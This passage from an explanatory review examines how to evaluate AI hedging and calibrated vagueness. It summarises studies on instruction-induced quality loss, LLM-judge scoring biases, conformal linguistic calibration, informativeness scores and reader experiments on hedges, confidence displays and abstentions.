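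The rewriting test is more persuasive, but it measured length rather than claims, and a model with a full draft to copy from is likely to write something long. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports a similar test that measured judged quality. Asking the open model Qwen3-8B to write directly in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, lowered the quality of its writing by 13.7 percentage points. When the model wrote freely first and converted the text afterwards, the loss was 6.1 points. The converted versions still scored higher when the judge saw the text without markup.

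The rewriting step can distort hedging, because models often change how certain a text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases sounded more or less certain than the original. Across all the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Instructions designed to prevent this reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause.

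An evaluator who applies the test to hedging should therefore score the wording of the rewrites as well as count their claims. If the rewrites keep the claims and add the hedges, then claims and hedges are compatible, and a developer can avoid the loss by adding hedges in a separate step, as Yeh and colleagues did. If claims still disappear, the hedges may be displacing content, or the model may be dropping claims it can't easily hedge.

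### Comparing with base models

To test whether instruction tuning causes the problem, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues applied the same bans to the base versions of the three models, which had only been pretrained. The average comprehensiveness rating GPT-4o gave the answers fell by 8% for base Llama and 11% for base Mistral, and rose by 7% for base Qwen. For the tuned versions, it fell by 25.9%, 17.4% and 48.1% respectively. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning creates the fragility.

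The evidence is strong for Qwen but much weaker for Llama and Mistral. Base Llama lost 23% under the ban on "the", almost as much as tuned Llama's 24.2%, although its loss was less consistent from prompt to prompt. Base Llama's average loss across all the bans looks small partly because the two bans that covered bullet points improved its answers. Base Mistral lost 24% without "the", more than tuned Mistral did. The base models' unconstrained answers scored only about 6 out of 10, so their scores had less room to drop. The published compliance figures cover only tuned models, and a base model that ignored a ban would show little effect from it.

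*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) complicates the claim further. The experiment used software, rather than an instruction, to block a model's first choice at the start of almost every word, which forced the model to find another wording. Under the mildest blocking, base Qwen 2.5 7B still solved 8% of the school mathematics problems it could normally solve, and the tuned version solved 48%. Tuning gave no such advantage to Llama models of similar size.

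Both results could be right, because accuracy in mathematics and comprehensiveness are different things. But blocking words made answers about 1.4 times as long, whereas telling models to avoid words made them much shorter. Some of the extra length may be repetition, but the difference fits the idea that models cut their answers short because they have read a restriction, rather than because the words are unavailable.

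The base-model test is optional for most evaluations of hedging. It helps explain where a loss comes from, but chatbot users get the tuned model either way.

### Scoring answers together or alone

The measured loss in quality can depend on whether the judge compares answers in pairs or scores each one alone. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same Llama answers written under the bans, pairwise scoring showed a 23.4% loss and standalone scoring showed 3.5%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that standalone scoring misses most of the damage. A judge who reads only the 55-word explanation of vaccines sees an accurate, fluent paragraph and may not notice what is missing.

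This is plausible, but the two methods also measured different things. The standalone score averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and its prompt instructed the judge to ignore formatting. The pairwise score measured comprehensiveness. Its prompt listed "structured explanation" as part of comprehensiveness and instructed the judge to use the full scale. It is therefore not surprising that banning bullet points did not lower standalone scores but lowered pairwise scores by 12.9%. To measure the effect of seeing both answers, an evaluator would have to keep the criteria and the scale the same.

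Pairwise scoring can also exaggerate differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers that a judge had ranked lower, making their tone more assertive without changing their facts. This changed the judge's preference in 35.5% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer alone. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, judges gave them the same score 85–93% of the time when scoring each alone, but declared a tie only 2–7% of the time when comparing them directly.

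Their judges were Llama and Qwen models, so GPT-4o may behave differently. But a hedging instruction, unlike a ban on commas, removes the kind of assertive tone that swayed those judges. The pairwise result for hedging therefore needs more caution than the results for the bans, even if LLM judges don't generally penalise hedges.

Length is a less likely explanation. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that GPT-4o had almost no preference between ordinary answers and padded versions nearly three times as long, and only a slight preference for answers with headings and bullet points. However, in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge chose a winner.

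Human ratings also suggest that the bans made answers worse. Ten people with graduate-level education in science or technology compared the answers without knowing which were constrained. They rated the constrained answers lower on comprehensiveness, by 27.0% for Llama, 17.4% for Mistral and 46.9% for Qwen, close to the LLM judges' figures. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues stress that ratings for information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings for conciseness and readability. But their average for information leaves out correctness, which fell less, and including it lowers the range to 1.3 to 2.0. Correctness ratings still fell by 6–22%, which is odd because a shorter answer need not be less accurate. The raters' overall impression of an answer may have influenced all their scores.

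Well-designed standalone scoring can detect losses. Kaplan had a judge rate each answer alone on a seven-point scale and detected a loss of half a point, though some of the damage was outright errors, which are easier to spot than omissions. For a hedging instruction, it makes sense to use both standalone and pairwise scoring with the same criteria, and to include pairs of unconstrained answers in each. If pairwise scoring shows a large loss but standalone scores and the claim count don't, the judge is probably reacting to tone.

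### Whether newer models lose as much

The bans also hurt some larger or newer models. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from 2024, lost 31.0%, and Qwen3-30B lost 37.9%. But Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the hedging instruction only on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and there appears to be no published replication on 2026 frontier models.

The nearest evidence concerns formatting. Lee and colleagues asked models to answer reasoning questions in machine-readable formats such as JSON. The instruction alone lowered GPT-5 nano's accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average, but it caused no average loss for three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano. Some of the reported losses may not be due to the formats. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

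Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that commercial models' resistance to the effects of formatting instructions doesn't extend to word bans, because GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, gave much worse answers under such bans. But GPT-4o-mini is older than the three models that resisted, so age could explain the difference just as well. If it does, a hedging instruction may remove much less from current models' answers.

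*Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) tested AI agents with a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name conflicts they had not resolved. With this instruction, most of the agents escalated more cases and were less accurate. The experiment measured task success, not how full the explanations were, so it doesn't show that the agents' answers contained less. But it does show that an instruction to be humble can still worsen performance in 2026, even when it bans no words and doesn't ask for a hedge in every sentence.

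## Testing less specific answers as an alternative

A model that is unsure of "1931" can give a less specific answer that it does know, such as "the early 1930s". In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out that such an answer shows how precisely the model can answer, whereas "probably March 10, 1879" could mean that the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

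Language models often get part of a fact right. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT several times when a man named Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right. An evaluator who accepts only the exact date would conclude that the model had no information about when Bils was born.

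This constraint is hard to test because any answer becomes true if it is vague enough. The evaluator needs a way to decide how broad an answer should be, and a score that reflects how much information the reader loses when an answer is vague.

### Widening an answer until it is right often enough

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) treat an answer as a set of possibilities. "1931" allows one year, "the early 1930s" allows several, and "I don't know" allows them all. Their method widens the set until the answers are true at a rate the user has chosen.

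It starts by asking the model the same question 100 times. Suppose the model gives 1931 as our bridge's opening year in 60 answers, 1932 in 12, 1930 in 10, 1926 in 10 and 1933 in 8. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, so differences in wording don't count as disagreement.

The set starts with the most common answer and grows at each step by adding the remaining answer most similar to those already in it. So 1933 is added before 1926, although the model gave 1926 more often. Adding answers by frequency would produce sets like "1926 or 1930–32", which are hard to phrase naturally.

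For each set, a language model then writes a claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the others. The prompt presents the set as the beliefs of someone who may be mistaken. Without that framing, the model often ignored answers it judged false.

The last step is calibration. Ninety of the 100 answers fall in the early 1930s, but the claim may be less than 90% likely to be true, because a model can repeat the same mistake. To check this, the evaluator runs the procedure on questions with known answers, say about 500 other bridges, and records how often the claims are true at each width. The last column of this table gives invented results for an overconfident model, unlike the well-calibrated one in the earlier examples.

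| Years in the set | Answers covered, of 100 | Claim | True at this coverage, over 500 bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 60 | "1931" | 48% |
| 1931–32 | 72 | "1931 or 1932" | 59% |
| 1930–32 | 82 | "Between 1930 and 1932" | 69% |
| 1930–33 | 90 | "The early 1930s" | 84% |
| 1926 and 1930–33 | 100 | "The late 1920s or early 1930s" | 93% |

Suppose the user wants claims that are true at least 80% of the time. The model's claim then has to cover 90 of its 100 answers, so it says "the early 1930s". The raw counts would have allowed "between 1930 and 1932", but claims with that much coverage were true only 69% of the time. The method also requires a statistical margin. A result of 84% gives 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 80% if it was measured on 500 bridges, but not if it was measured on 50.

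The guarantee applies to the average over questions like the ones used for calibration. It doesn't mean that this particular claim has an 80% chance of being true, and it may fail on questions about a different subject, such as chemistry.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of short factual questions. A small Llama 3 model answered the questions, and GPT-4o wrote the broader claims. On new questions, the share of true claims stayed close to the guaranteed level. On the harder set, the small model's broad answers were true more often than GPT-4o's exact answers, 38% of which were right.

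That comparison is weak evidence of which answers were more useful, because the researchers instructed the grader to accept "Something" where the correct answer was "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A separate measure of informativeness fell steadily as the claims became broader. The researchers also trained a model to do the rewriting in one step. At a high confidence setting, it changed a claim that Carl Rackemann had played 10 one-day internationals into a claim that the number was a positive integer.

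### Whether models broaden their answers unprompted

Conformal linguistic calibration uses a procedure outside the model to decide whether to broaden an answer. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) investigates whether models have the internal information to make that decision themselves. A Gricean retreat, named after Grice's maxims, is a move from a specific statement to a more general one that the speaker has grounds for. For example, someone who doesn't know where in Australia the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can still say that he was born in Australia.

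The experiment used Pythia, a family of older open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their training text, The Pile, is public and searchable, so the researchers could check which names the models had seen. They turned about 4,500 facts of eight kinds, including birthplaces and company headquarters, into unfinished sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in". They then replaced the real names with invented ones that sounded similar. In the samples they checked, real names appeared in the training text a median of 112 to 1,989 times, depending on the kind of fact, and invented names a median of 0 to 2 times.

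The researchers trained two probes on the models' activations. The first used the activations at the end of the name to predict whether the name was real or invented. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for models with more than 2 billion parameters, and it worked best just before the middle layers. The second used the activations immediately before the completion to predict whether the model was about to write something specific, like "Victoria", or something generic, like "a region in Australia". It did no better than chance in the early layers but was much more accurate in later ones. An LLM judge had labelled the completions as specific or generic, and its labels matched those of human annotators 87% of the time.

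The models had both kinds of information but didn't combine them. They overwhelmingly wrote specific completions for real and invented names alike, even though an invented person has no birthplace. One possible explanation was that an early word commits a model to a specific answer. To test this, the researchers measured the probability the models assigned to ready-made completions. The larger models still rated false specific completions as more probable than true generic ones. The smaller models favoured the generic ones. The researchers suggest that small models store rare names poorly and so favour common words, which means this result probably doesn't reflect caution.

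It is unclear how well these results apply to current chatbots. The Pythia models had only been pretrained, and in ordinary text "was born in" nearly always comes before the name of a place. Some of the generic alternatives, such as "his hometown", were also odd and almost uninformative, so a model could favour the place name for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The first probe detects unfamiliar names, not uncertain facts. A famous bridge may appear in the training data a thousand times without the model learning when it opened. A closer test would use an instruction-tuned model and compare facts it has learned with facts it hasn't learned about equally familiar subjects.

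### Scoring truth and informativeness together

The answer "some time in history" is true of any past event, so an evaluator has to report truth and informativeness together. In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed scoring both. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct at any listed level of detail, and gave more credit for more detailed levels.

For dates, Ellinger and Groh base the credit on the width of the answer:

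informativeness = log(1,000 ÷ w) ÷ log(1,000 ÷ d)

Here w is the number of years the answer spans and d is the length of a day in years, 1/365. An answer that gives the exact day has an informativeness of 1, and one that spans a thousand years has an informativeness of 0. A true answer scores points equal to its informativeness, a false answer scores −1, and declining to answer scores 0. The table applies this scoring to the bridge example, using the earlier model whose confidence matches its accuracy.

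| Answer | Chance of being true | Informativeness if true | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 60% | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| "The early 1930s" | 90% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| "The 1930s" | 90% | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| "The twentieth century" | 100% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| "Some time in history" | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The exact year would need to be about 85% likely to beat "the early 1930s". But the formula assumes a reader who starts out choosing from a thousand years, so "the 1930s" earns 0.36 even if the reader already knew the decade and learned nothing. A better formula would replace the thousand years with the range the reader starts from, and the day with the finest detail the reader could use.

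Other facts don't come with a width in years. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, instead count how many things a claim could be true of:

informativeness = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of that type)

The public database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. The counts are rough because they depend on who has an entry in Wikidata.

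*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to rate how general the terms in a free text are, from 0 to 100. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" gets 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" gets 82. The model put 89% of pairs of answers to the same question in the right order. On the full answers that Ellinger and Groh collected, its scores matched human judgments less closely than a simple word count did, and combining the two worked best. The model is better suited to detecting a general drift towards vagueness than to scoring individual answers.

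### Training models to choose the level of detail

Ellinger and Groh also trained models to give less specific answers. They asked each model 20 times for the birth and death dates and places of well-known people, and found the most detailed answer that at least 16 of the 20 replies (80%) supported. They then trained the model to give that answer directly, or to say "I don't know" if the replies had too little in common. In the bridge example, 1931 would fail this test with 60% support and "the 1930s" would pass with 90%.

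The table gives their results for dates. "One fixed level" means cutting back any answer more specific than a set level to that level, which was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the other models. The researchers picked the level that scored best on the test questions, which gives this method an advantage.

| Model | Untrained: true | Untrained: score | One fixed level: true | One fixed level: score | Trained: true | Trained: score |
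|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% | −0.74 | 87% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | −0.24 | 75% | 0.15 | 70% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 0.20 | 84% | 0.29 | 70% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | −0.03 | 83% | 0.30 | 63% | 0.16 |

The fixed level of detail is best for every model if only truth counts. But LFM2.5's answers in centuries are so uninformative that it scores barely more than a model that declines every question. Training did clearly better than the fixed level only for Ministral. It did clearly worse for Gemma, and its lead for Qwen could be chance. Prompting helped less. Asking the untrained models for a level of detail they were confident about raised their scores for dates by at most 0.10.

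An evaluator also has to check that a model gives less specific answers when it is unsure, just as a model that hedges has to hedge the right claims. Ellinger and Groh compared the questions on which each model had been least and most confident before training. For every model and question set, training made answers less specific more often on the low-confidence questions. The size of the effect varied widely. For Qwen on one set, the odds of a less specific answer were about 11 times as high on low-confidence questions as on high-confidence ones, but for LFM2.5 on another set they were only 1.3 times as high.

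Ranking answers by truth first and detail second doesn't solve the problem of empty answers. Ellinger and Groh tried a rule that ranked true answers above abstentions and abstentions above false answers, and used detail only to choose between two true answers. Under this rule, generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against all four models, trained or not.

### When a broad answer serves the reader

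Broadening helps most when a model's details are often wrong. Goren and colleagues split long answers into claims and replaced the ones the model was less sure of with broader versions. LLM judges that could look facts up then chose the more useful answer without knowing which was which. The broadened answer won 58 of 100 comparisons and the original won 21, with 21 ties. For gpt-oss-120b, which made many errors, the broadened answer won 18 of 20. For GPT-5.2, which made far fewer, the broadened answer won 3 and lost 12, often because it was less informative without being more correct. At high settings, the method can also remove the information a person asked for. For example, someone who asked why a friend had stopped replying after an argument was told that the friend "may be experiencing an emotion".

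When most claims are sound, deleting the doubtful ones works nearly as well as making them less specific. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts. The evidence supported 92% of the claims in the original answers. They gave 1 point for a supported claim, 0.6 for a supported broader version and −1 for an unsupported claim. The average score was 0.85 without editing, 0.90 with deletion and 0.91 with broadening. Withholding whole answers lowered it to 0.61.

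These experiments didn't compare broad answers with hedged exact ones, so for now the choice depends on what the reader needs. A broad answer is enough for the reader sorting photographs by decade, while a hedged exact one suits a reader who needs the year and can check it. People may also repeat the broad answer more accurately, because "the early 1930s" has no separate hedge for them to drop.

A hedged exact answer is also better when the candidates have little in common. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that is uncertain which of several cities is the largest in the United States and answers "a coastal city". That is true of New York, but "probably Los Angeles" would at least give the reader something to look up.

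In the bridge example, the model can give both a broad answer and a hedged specific one: "Almost certainly the early 1930s, and probably 1931." If readers took this at face value and gave the year a 60% chance and the decade 90%, their Brier scores would be 0.24 for the year and 0.09 for the decade. Each equals the best score that any of the four original answers achieved on that question. A comparison of hedged and broad answers should therefore include a version that combines them.

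## Running experiments with readers

Using Brier scores to evaluate the bridge answers assumes that readers take "probably 1931" at face value. An evaluator can test this only by giving people the answers and recording how they respond. In the experiments so far, the results depend heavily on which answers are hedged and whether readers can check them.

### Hedges placed at random

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that later researchers have borrowed from. Each of the 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer unaided, and they could consult any source. The AI answer was right for four questions and wrong for the other four, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 50%. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and the data were collected that September, so the results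 are evidence about readers, not about today's models.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw the AI answers without hedges. Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers, one in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and the other in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The fourth group saw no AI answers and didn't know there was an AI system. Each hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of an answer, and the rest of the text stayed the same. The missing "Yes" or "No" may account for some of the effect.

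| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Wanted to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

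(The percentages are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and between questions, so the rows don't average out exactly.)

Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker, non-significant effects in the same direction. When they compared the two kinds of hedge directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, so the results don't show that first-person wording works better on either measure. The one clear difference was that people who saw first-person hedges were less keen to use the system.

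Placing hedges at random matters because a model that chose where to hedge would probably do so on the harder questions. People might then disagree with the hedged answers because the questions were hard, and the evaluator couldn't separate this from the effect of the wording. With random placement, the questions behind hedged and unhedged answers are equally hard on average, so any difference in how people treat the answers comes from the hedge.

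The drawback is that the hedges were random. A hedged answer in this experiment was as likely to be right as an unhedged one, so nobody could do better by trusting the unhedged answers more. Accuracy rose because the AI was wrong half the time, so people did better when they relied on it less. The group without AI got the most questions right and searched the internet for about 93% of its answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged AI answers.

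The hedges also seem to have made people warier of answers that had none. When the AI was wrong and hedged in the first person, people answered 52.0% of the questions correctly. When it was wrong and didn't hedge, the same people got 43.6% right, well above the 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. If Kim and colleagues had shown everyone a mixture and compared only the hedged answers with the unhedged ones, they would have found almost no effect on accuracy (75.7% against 73.6%). An experiment on hedging therefore needs a separate group that sees no hedges.

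Random hedges could easily lower people's accuracy if the AI were right more often. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. Because half the AI's answers were right, hedging raised overall accuracy by nearly 2 percentage points. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, hedging would have lowered overall accuracy by about 9 points (0.9 × 11.7 − 0.1 × 15.2).

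Kim and colleagues also logged clicks. Depending on the group, people reported using the linked sources for 64–72% of the questions but clicked on a link for only 31–35%. Some had apparently read only the titles of the links.

### Hedges placed on errors

A developer wants a model to hedge on the answers it gets wrong rather than at random. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, from September 2026, tests how much readers gain when it does this. It uses a puzzle in which a person can see the target pattern and tells an AI model which pieces to place, but can't see the pieces or the model's board. The 210 participants read recordings of these sessions and said at each move whether they would carry on or intervene, for example by asking the model to undo the move or explain it.

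The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 41 to 43. One group read the model's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. Three groups read messages with an added description of the piece the model had actually placed, and two of these groups also saw hedges. The last group read the original messages but could see the board.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
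|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original messages and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

For the third row, the researchers, who knew which moves were correct, hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People accepted the hedged moves 34% of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw the same descriptions without hedges. They accepted right moves 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the group without hedges, but this difference was not significant. People who saw the well-placed hedges caught errors about as well as people who could see the board.

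No real model can hedge this way, because it would have to know which of its moves were wrong. For the fourth row, the researchers asked the model separately how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They added a hedge whenever its probabilities were spread widely enough. These hedges fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of them were on errors. Hedging at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all the moves in this part of the experiment were wrong.

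Compared with descriptions alone, the model's own hedges made no significant difference to what people accepted. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on the wrong moves they marked, and from 87% to 49% on the right moves they marked by mistake. The overall rates in the table imply that, in every 100 moves, the model's hedges would stop people accepting about 4 wrong moves and 7 right ones. Perfectly placed hedges would stop them accepting about 13 wrong moves and 2 right ones.

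With about 42 people in each group, "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the model's hedges had no effect. Acceptance of errors fell by 16 points, which would matter to any developer, but this experiment couldn't distinguish that fall from chance (p = 0.22). The drop in acceptance of right moves from 78.6% to 60.1% would be serious damage if real, but it wasn't significant either (p = 0.09). Even the overall benefit of the perfectly placed hedges, which reduced acceptance of wrong moves from 57.1% to 36.4%, was only just significant (p = 0.049). The experiment is good evidence that the placement of hedges matters, but a larger one is needed to establish how much.

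The paper cites Kim and colleagues as finding that hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. That is wrong about the first-person hedges, which raised accuracy by about 9 points. The two experiments are still compatible. Both the random hedges and the model's own hedges were poor indicators of which answers were wrong, but Kim and colleagues' participants could look up the answer when a hedge made them doubtful, while the puzzle participants could only accept or intervene. A misplaced hedge does less damage when it leads the reader to check a good source.

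### Separating hedges from detail

Telling a model to hedge can also make it leave out facts and examples. If readers respond differently to the hedged version, the cause could be the hedges or the missing detail. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied hedging and detail separately in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*.

The 304 participants each judged 24 claims, half of them factual and half matters of opinion. They rated each claim from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and could then change their rating. The responses had either one fact and one source, or at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. Their wording was hedged, plain or emphatic (using words such as "undoubtedly").

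On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Extra detail added about 3.7 points and multiplied the odds of someone switching sides by about 2.4. Plain wording roughly doubled those odds compared with hedged wording, but emphatic wording had no clear effect on them. Comparing hedged answers with emphatic ones would therefore understate how much hedging reduces the persuasive effect of a plain answer.

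The AI was always right on the factual claims, so a hedge could only hinder people. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 80% after reading its responses. The experiment shows that hedging a true answer has a downside, but it can't show whether hedges protect people from false answers or whether extra detail makes false answers more convincing. An experiment on hedging needs both right and wrong answers, in known proportions.

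In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, adding a description of the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57%, even without a hedge. The participants knew which piece the person had asked for, so they could check a precise description against the request. A reader who has never heard of a particular bridge has nothing to check "1931" against, and may just find an exact year convincing. Whether detail exposes errors or makes them more believable probably depends on what the reader already knows, so an evaluator should choose readers who know about as much as the real users.

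Wu and colleagues also asked people which side the AI had taken, and in about 10% of cases they got it wrong. People who made this mistake were much more likely to move away from the AI's actual position. Asking this takes a few seconds and lets the evaluator see whether a reader rejected an answer or misunderstood it.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

Yona and colleagues argued that a model can keep its caveats brief by flagging only the doubtful parts of a long answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested a similar idea in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, using scores and colours instead of hedging words. They followed Kim and colleagues' design of eight medical questions, four of which the AI answered correctly. Each of the 192 participants saw one of four displays: a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, red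 shading on individual words, or no information about uncertainty.

People who saw shaded words, the most precise display of uncertainty, agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty. A score for the whole answer had no significant effect on agreement, but it made people slightly less confident in their own answers. The diagram of reasoning steps lowered that confidence further, but it also made people less likely to check the AI's answer. The estimated chance of clicking on a link fell from 56% to 32%, and of searching the web from 34% to 25%. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised all the key information.

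None of the displays improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%. Inaccurate scores may be part of the reason. The researchers used the model's scores unaltered, including high confidence in wrong answers, because real users would see the same scores.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from the level of detail. The word shading showed how improbable each word was when the model wrote it, while the other two displays used the model's self-reported scores. A word can be improbable because there were several good ways to phrase the sentence, so the shading may have drawn attention to harmless words. The displays also looked completely different. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these choices as realistic, since each level of detail normally comes with its own method and display. That makes the results useful for choosing between products. A cleaner test of the argument about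 local hedges would take one confidence estimate for each claim and express it in the same words, either beside the claim or at the end of the answer.

### Before and after readers learn the truth

The largest of these experiments had 5,151 participants, but each saw just one screenshot. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed people a chatbot's answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, a list of sources, a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or none of these. People rated the answer and the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

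The indicators had small effects even before people knew the truth. On a five-point scale, people gave answers marked as high-confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Ratings differed just as little between right answers (3.78) and wrong ones (3.63). The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose five times too high.

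Once people learned whether the chatbot's answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust in the chatbot or their impression of it. The answer's correctness had a large effect. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

Hedges may still be useful. Once someone has learned that an answer is wrong, a label showing how likely it was to be right adds no information. But outside an experiment, people usually have to act before they find out whether an answer is right, and often they never find out. Researchers testing whether hedges improve decisions should measure those decisions before revealing the correct answers.

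An indicator may still affect a chatbot's reputation. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points when the indicator had shown high confidence and by 0.41 when it had shown low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly. Some of the difference may arise because people trusted the confident answers more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. A single answer also can't show whether people learn over time which hedges to take seriously. To test that, researchers would have to give people a series of answers with feedback after each one, and record how they treated the later answers.

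The researchers also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. Even a well-calibrated score could badly mislead one user, who thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer and there was no need to check it again.

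General warnings seem to be a poor substitute for hedges on particular answers. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave some of their 500 participants a standard disclaimer and the others cards explaining the risks of asking language models about health. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, but they didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a model. The experiment didn't test whether people chose well. Still, a general warning, like an "I may be wrong" attached to every answer, doesn't help readers identify which answers to doubt.

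### When the model declines to answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared true answers, false answers and abstentions, which they call refusals, within the same sessions. Each of the 599 participants read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. For one group, the AI answered every question. For the others, it declined 2 or 4 of the 18, with or without an explanation. In every group, half of the answers it gave were false.

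People were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with abstentions. They rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale, so they noticed, at least to some extent, that something was wrong, but still preferred a false answer to none.

When the AI declined a question, the unexplained reply was "I'm unable to answer that question." The explained version added that the AI had found conflicting information, or not enough relevant information. When the AI declined only 2 questions, the explanation raised satisfaction with those replies from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it declined 4, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, not a significant change. The explanation may have helped because it makes clear that the AI is abstaining, while the short reply leaves open whether the AI lacks the knowledge or is unwilling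 to share it.

Even 1.91 is a poor score. Over the whole session, people whose AI declined twice with an explanation gave an average rating of 3.21, compared with 3.38 for people whose AI always answered. But the groups' ratings of the system as a whole at the end, on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness, did not differ significantly. Abstentions could therefore appear seriously damaging or harmless, depending on whether an evaluator asks only about individual replies or only about the whole system at the end.

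Nahar and colleagues found that when an AI declined some questions, people rated its remaining answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that never declined. The researchers take this to mean that people don't automatically recognise caution as good judgement. But people had no reason to do so in this experiment, because the researchers rotated the abstentions among the questions, and half of the remaining answers were false however often the AI declined. A fairer test would use a model that declines the questions it would have got wrong, so that its other answers are more reliable, and would give people enough time to notice.

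Nahar and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure readers' need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. People with a strong need for closure rated the AI that always answered 0.41 points higher than the ones that sometimes declined. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a weak need for closure. This suggests that users who dislike abstentions may also be especially in need of protection from false answers.

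### What satisfaction and accuracy reward

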